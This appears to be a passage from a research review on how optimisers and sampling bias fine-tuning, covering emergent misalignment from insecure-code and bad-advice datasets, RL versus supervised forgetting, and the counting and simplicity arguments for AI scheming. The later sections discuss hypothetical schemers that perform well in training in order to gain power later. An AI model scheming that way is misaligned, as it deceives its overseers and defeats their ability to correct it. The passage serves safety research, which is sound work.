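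The figure of −0.73 probably overstates the correlation slightly, because Li and colleagues report the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, but the trend appeared in many layers. For three of the four datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code dataset did not have this problem.

A linear model trained by gradient descent behaves similarly, because fitting a new example changes its outputs on other inputs in proportion to their overlap with the new input. Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in language models. The more a model's internal activity on a test prompt overlapped with its activity on the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the two.

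Li and colleagues also rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice format. If the model were only inferring a malicious author from the content, the format should matter much less.

They also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment across datasets. The directions were very similar for medical and financial advice, but almost unrelated for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. These results count against a single universal misalignment direction, but not against the idea that different datasets strengthen several related characters, which would fit with the ten features Wang and colleagues found.

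### When the bias comes from sampling

Factors other than the optimiser can also bias fine-tuning towards some solutions over others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from answers written in advance, with reinforcement learning, where it learns from answers it has just produced. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on success, with no penalty for departing from the original model.

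The trade-off between learning and forgetting depends on the training settings, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, then compared the best trade-offs for each method. As models improved on the new task, their scores on older benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply for mathematics.

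The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model on inputs $x$ from the new task,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. It accounted for 71% of the variance in the language models. In a small image network, where training could run to convergence, it accounted for 96%. The size of the weight change accounted for 34% there, or 58% when weighted by Fisher information.

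The small network had to classify pictured digits as even or odd by answering with any digit of the right kind, so many solutions were equally good. Suppose that for a picture of an even digit, the original network gives 50% to "4", 10% to "6" and 40% to odd digits. If it samples its own answers and learns only from the correct ones, it moves towards 83% for "4" and 17% for "6". If it learns from a supervised dataset that always uses the label "6", it moves towards 100% for "6". Either way, the answers end up always correct, but the supervised dataset moves the network much further from its original probabilities.

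Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct samples gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original. In the example, the divergence is 0.51 after sampling and 2.30 with the fixed label. They also prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to the closest correct solution, but only if the set of possible models is convex, which is not true of neural networks. The proofs use KL divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above. This reversed divergence predicted forgetting almost as well, accounting for 93% of the variance in the small network.

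Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in another way too, because it can push the model away from wrong answers. To separate the two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions:

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also uses wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own outputs | Little forgetting | Little forgetting |
| Outputs from elsewhere | More forgetting | More forgetting |

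The source of the answers mattered, but the use of wrong answers did not. The strongest evidence against an effect of the training algorithm comes from two further supervised runs on the digit task. Supervised fine-tuning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning when the labels came from a network trained by reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned network forgot even less when Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on labels calculated to be as close as possible to the original network's outputs.

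An earlier explanation was that reinforcement learning changes only a few of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to a low-precision number format that rounds very small changes to zero. When they used higher precision, the updates were no longer sparse and performance was the same.

The bias in these experiments therefore comes from sampling. It resembles gradient descent's tendency to stay near its starting weights, but it concerns the model's probabilities rather than its weights, and changing the training data can reproduce it. This bias does not guarantee good behaviour, since Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward bad answers.

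### From SGD's preferences to a model's goals

Some researchers have tried to infer the goals of future AI systems from the kinds of solution that SGD favours. In a 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith discusses two arguments that training might produce systems that behave well while being trained because this helps them gain power later for their own purposes.

According to the counting argument, training seems more likely to produce a schemer if far more goals lead to scheming. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them would give it a reason to perform well for now. A system that performs well because it shares its trainers' goals can have only a limited range of goals.

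The simplicity argument for scheming assumes that SGD favours simple solutions. Many different goals could lead a model to scheme, so some of them are probably very simple, perhaps simpler than the goal the trainers intended. But a schemer also has to reason about how to pass its training, and this extra computation could make SGD less likely to produce one.

Each argument needs an assumption about the optimiser. *Counting arguments in AI safety* states the general principle that having more outcomes of one kind makes that kind more likely only if there is no strong reason to expect the other kind. The counting argument therefore requires that training have no bias strong enough to outweigh the difference in numbers. The simplicity argument requires that SGD favour goals that are simple to describe, and strongly enough to make up for the extra reasoning.

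In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the counting argument would also imply that neural networks fail on new data, because far more of the functions that fit a training set fail on other data than succeed on it. Networks usually do succeed on new data, so the number of functions of each kind must be a poor guide to what training produces.

The image experiments of Mingard and colleagues support this objection, because most of their training runs ended in the same few dozen functions. Much of that bias may come from the architecture rather than SGD, but the counting argument fails if anything in training makes some outcomes much more likely than others.

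A looser version of the counting argument is that many goals are compatible with good performance, so nobody should be confident that training finds the intended one. The objection does not apply to this version, which does not treat all goals as equally likely. But it is weak evidence for scheming in particular, because scheming is only one of the possible results.

Belrose and Pope's reply is also incomplete, because a network's success on new data of the same kind doesn't establish which goal it has when several goals lead to the same behaviour in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing network to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often kept running to the right. It hadn't reliably learned the intended goal, but nor had it learned the kind of arbitrary goal we would expect from simply counting the enormous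 number of possible goals.

The simplicity argument has a different weakness, because the simplicity that researchers find in neural networks is not simplicity of goals. *Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup* reviews an experiment in which networks classified most of the data with a simple feature and memorised the exceptions, although a slightly more complicated feature would have classified everything. A preference for the shortest overall description would have led the networks to learn the more complicated feature.

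Pope reviews many results on the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one example changes a network's output on another. Researchers can use the kernel to rank functions by how easily a network learns them, based on properties such as how rapidly the functions vary. Pope writes that it is much harder to rank them by "how much learning them inclines the network towards liking geese". The same difficulty applies to deception and power-seeking, and to any argument that infers a network's goals from norms or sharpness.

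Pope suggests measuring these preferences in pretrained language models, where pretraining has probably made meaningful behaviours easier to learn and so easier to relate to the kernel. Nadaf ran a small experiment of this kind, comparing Adam's first step with the direction of harmful answers. Ordinary chat scored higher on this measure than insecure code, so the measure would need much more work before anyone could use it to predict a model's goals.
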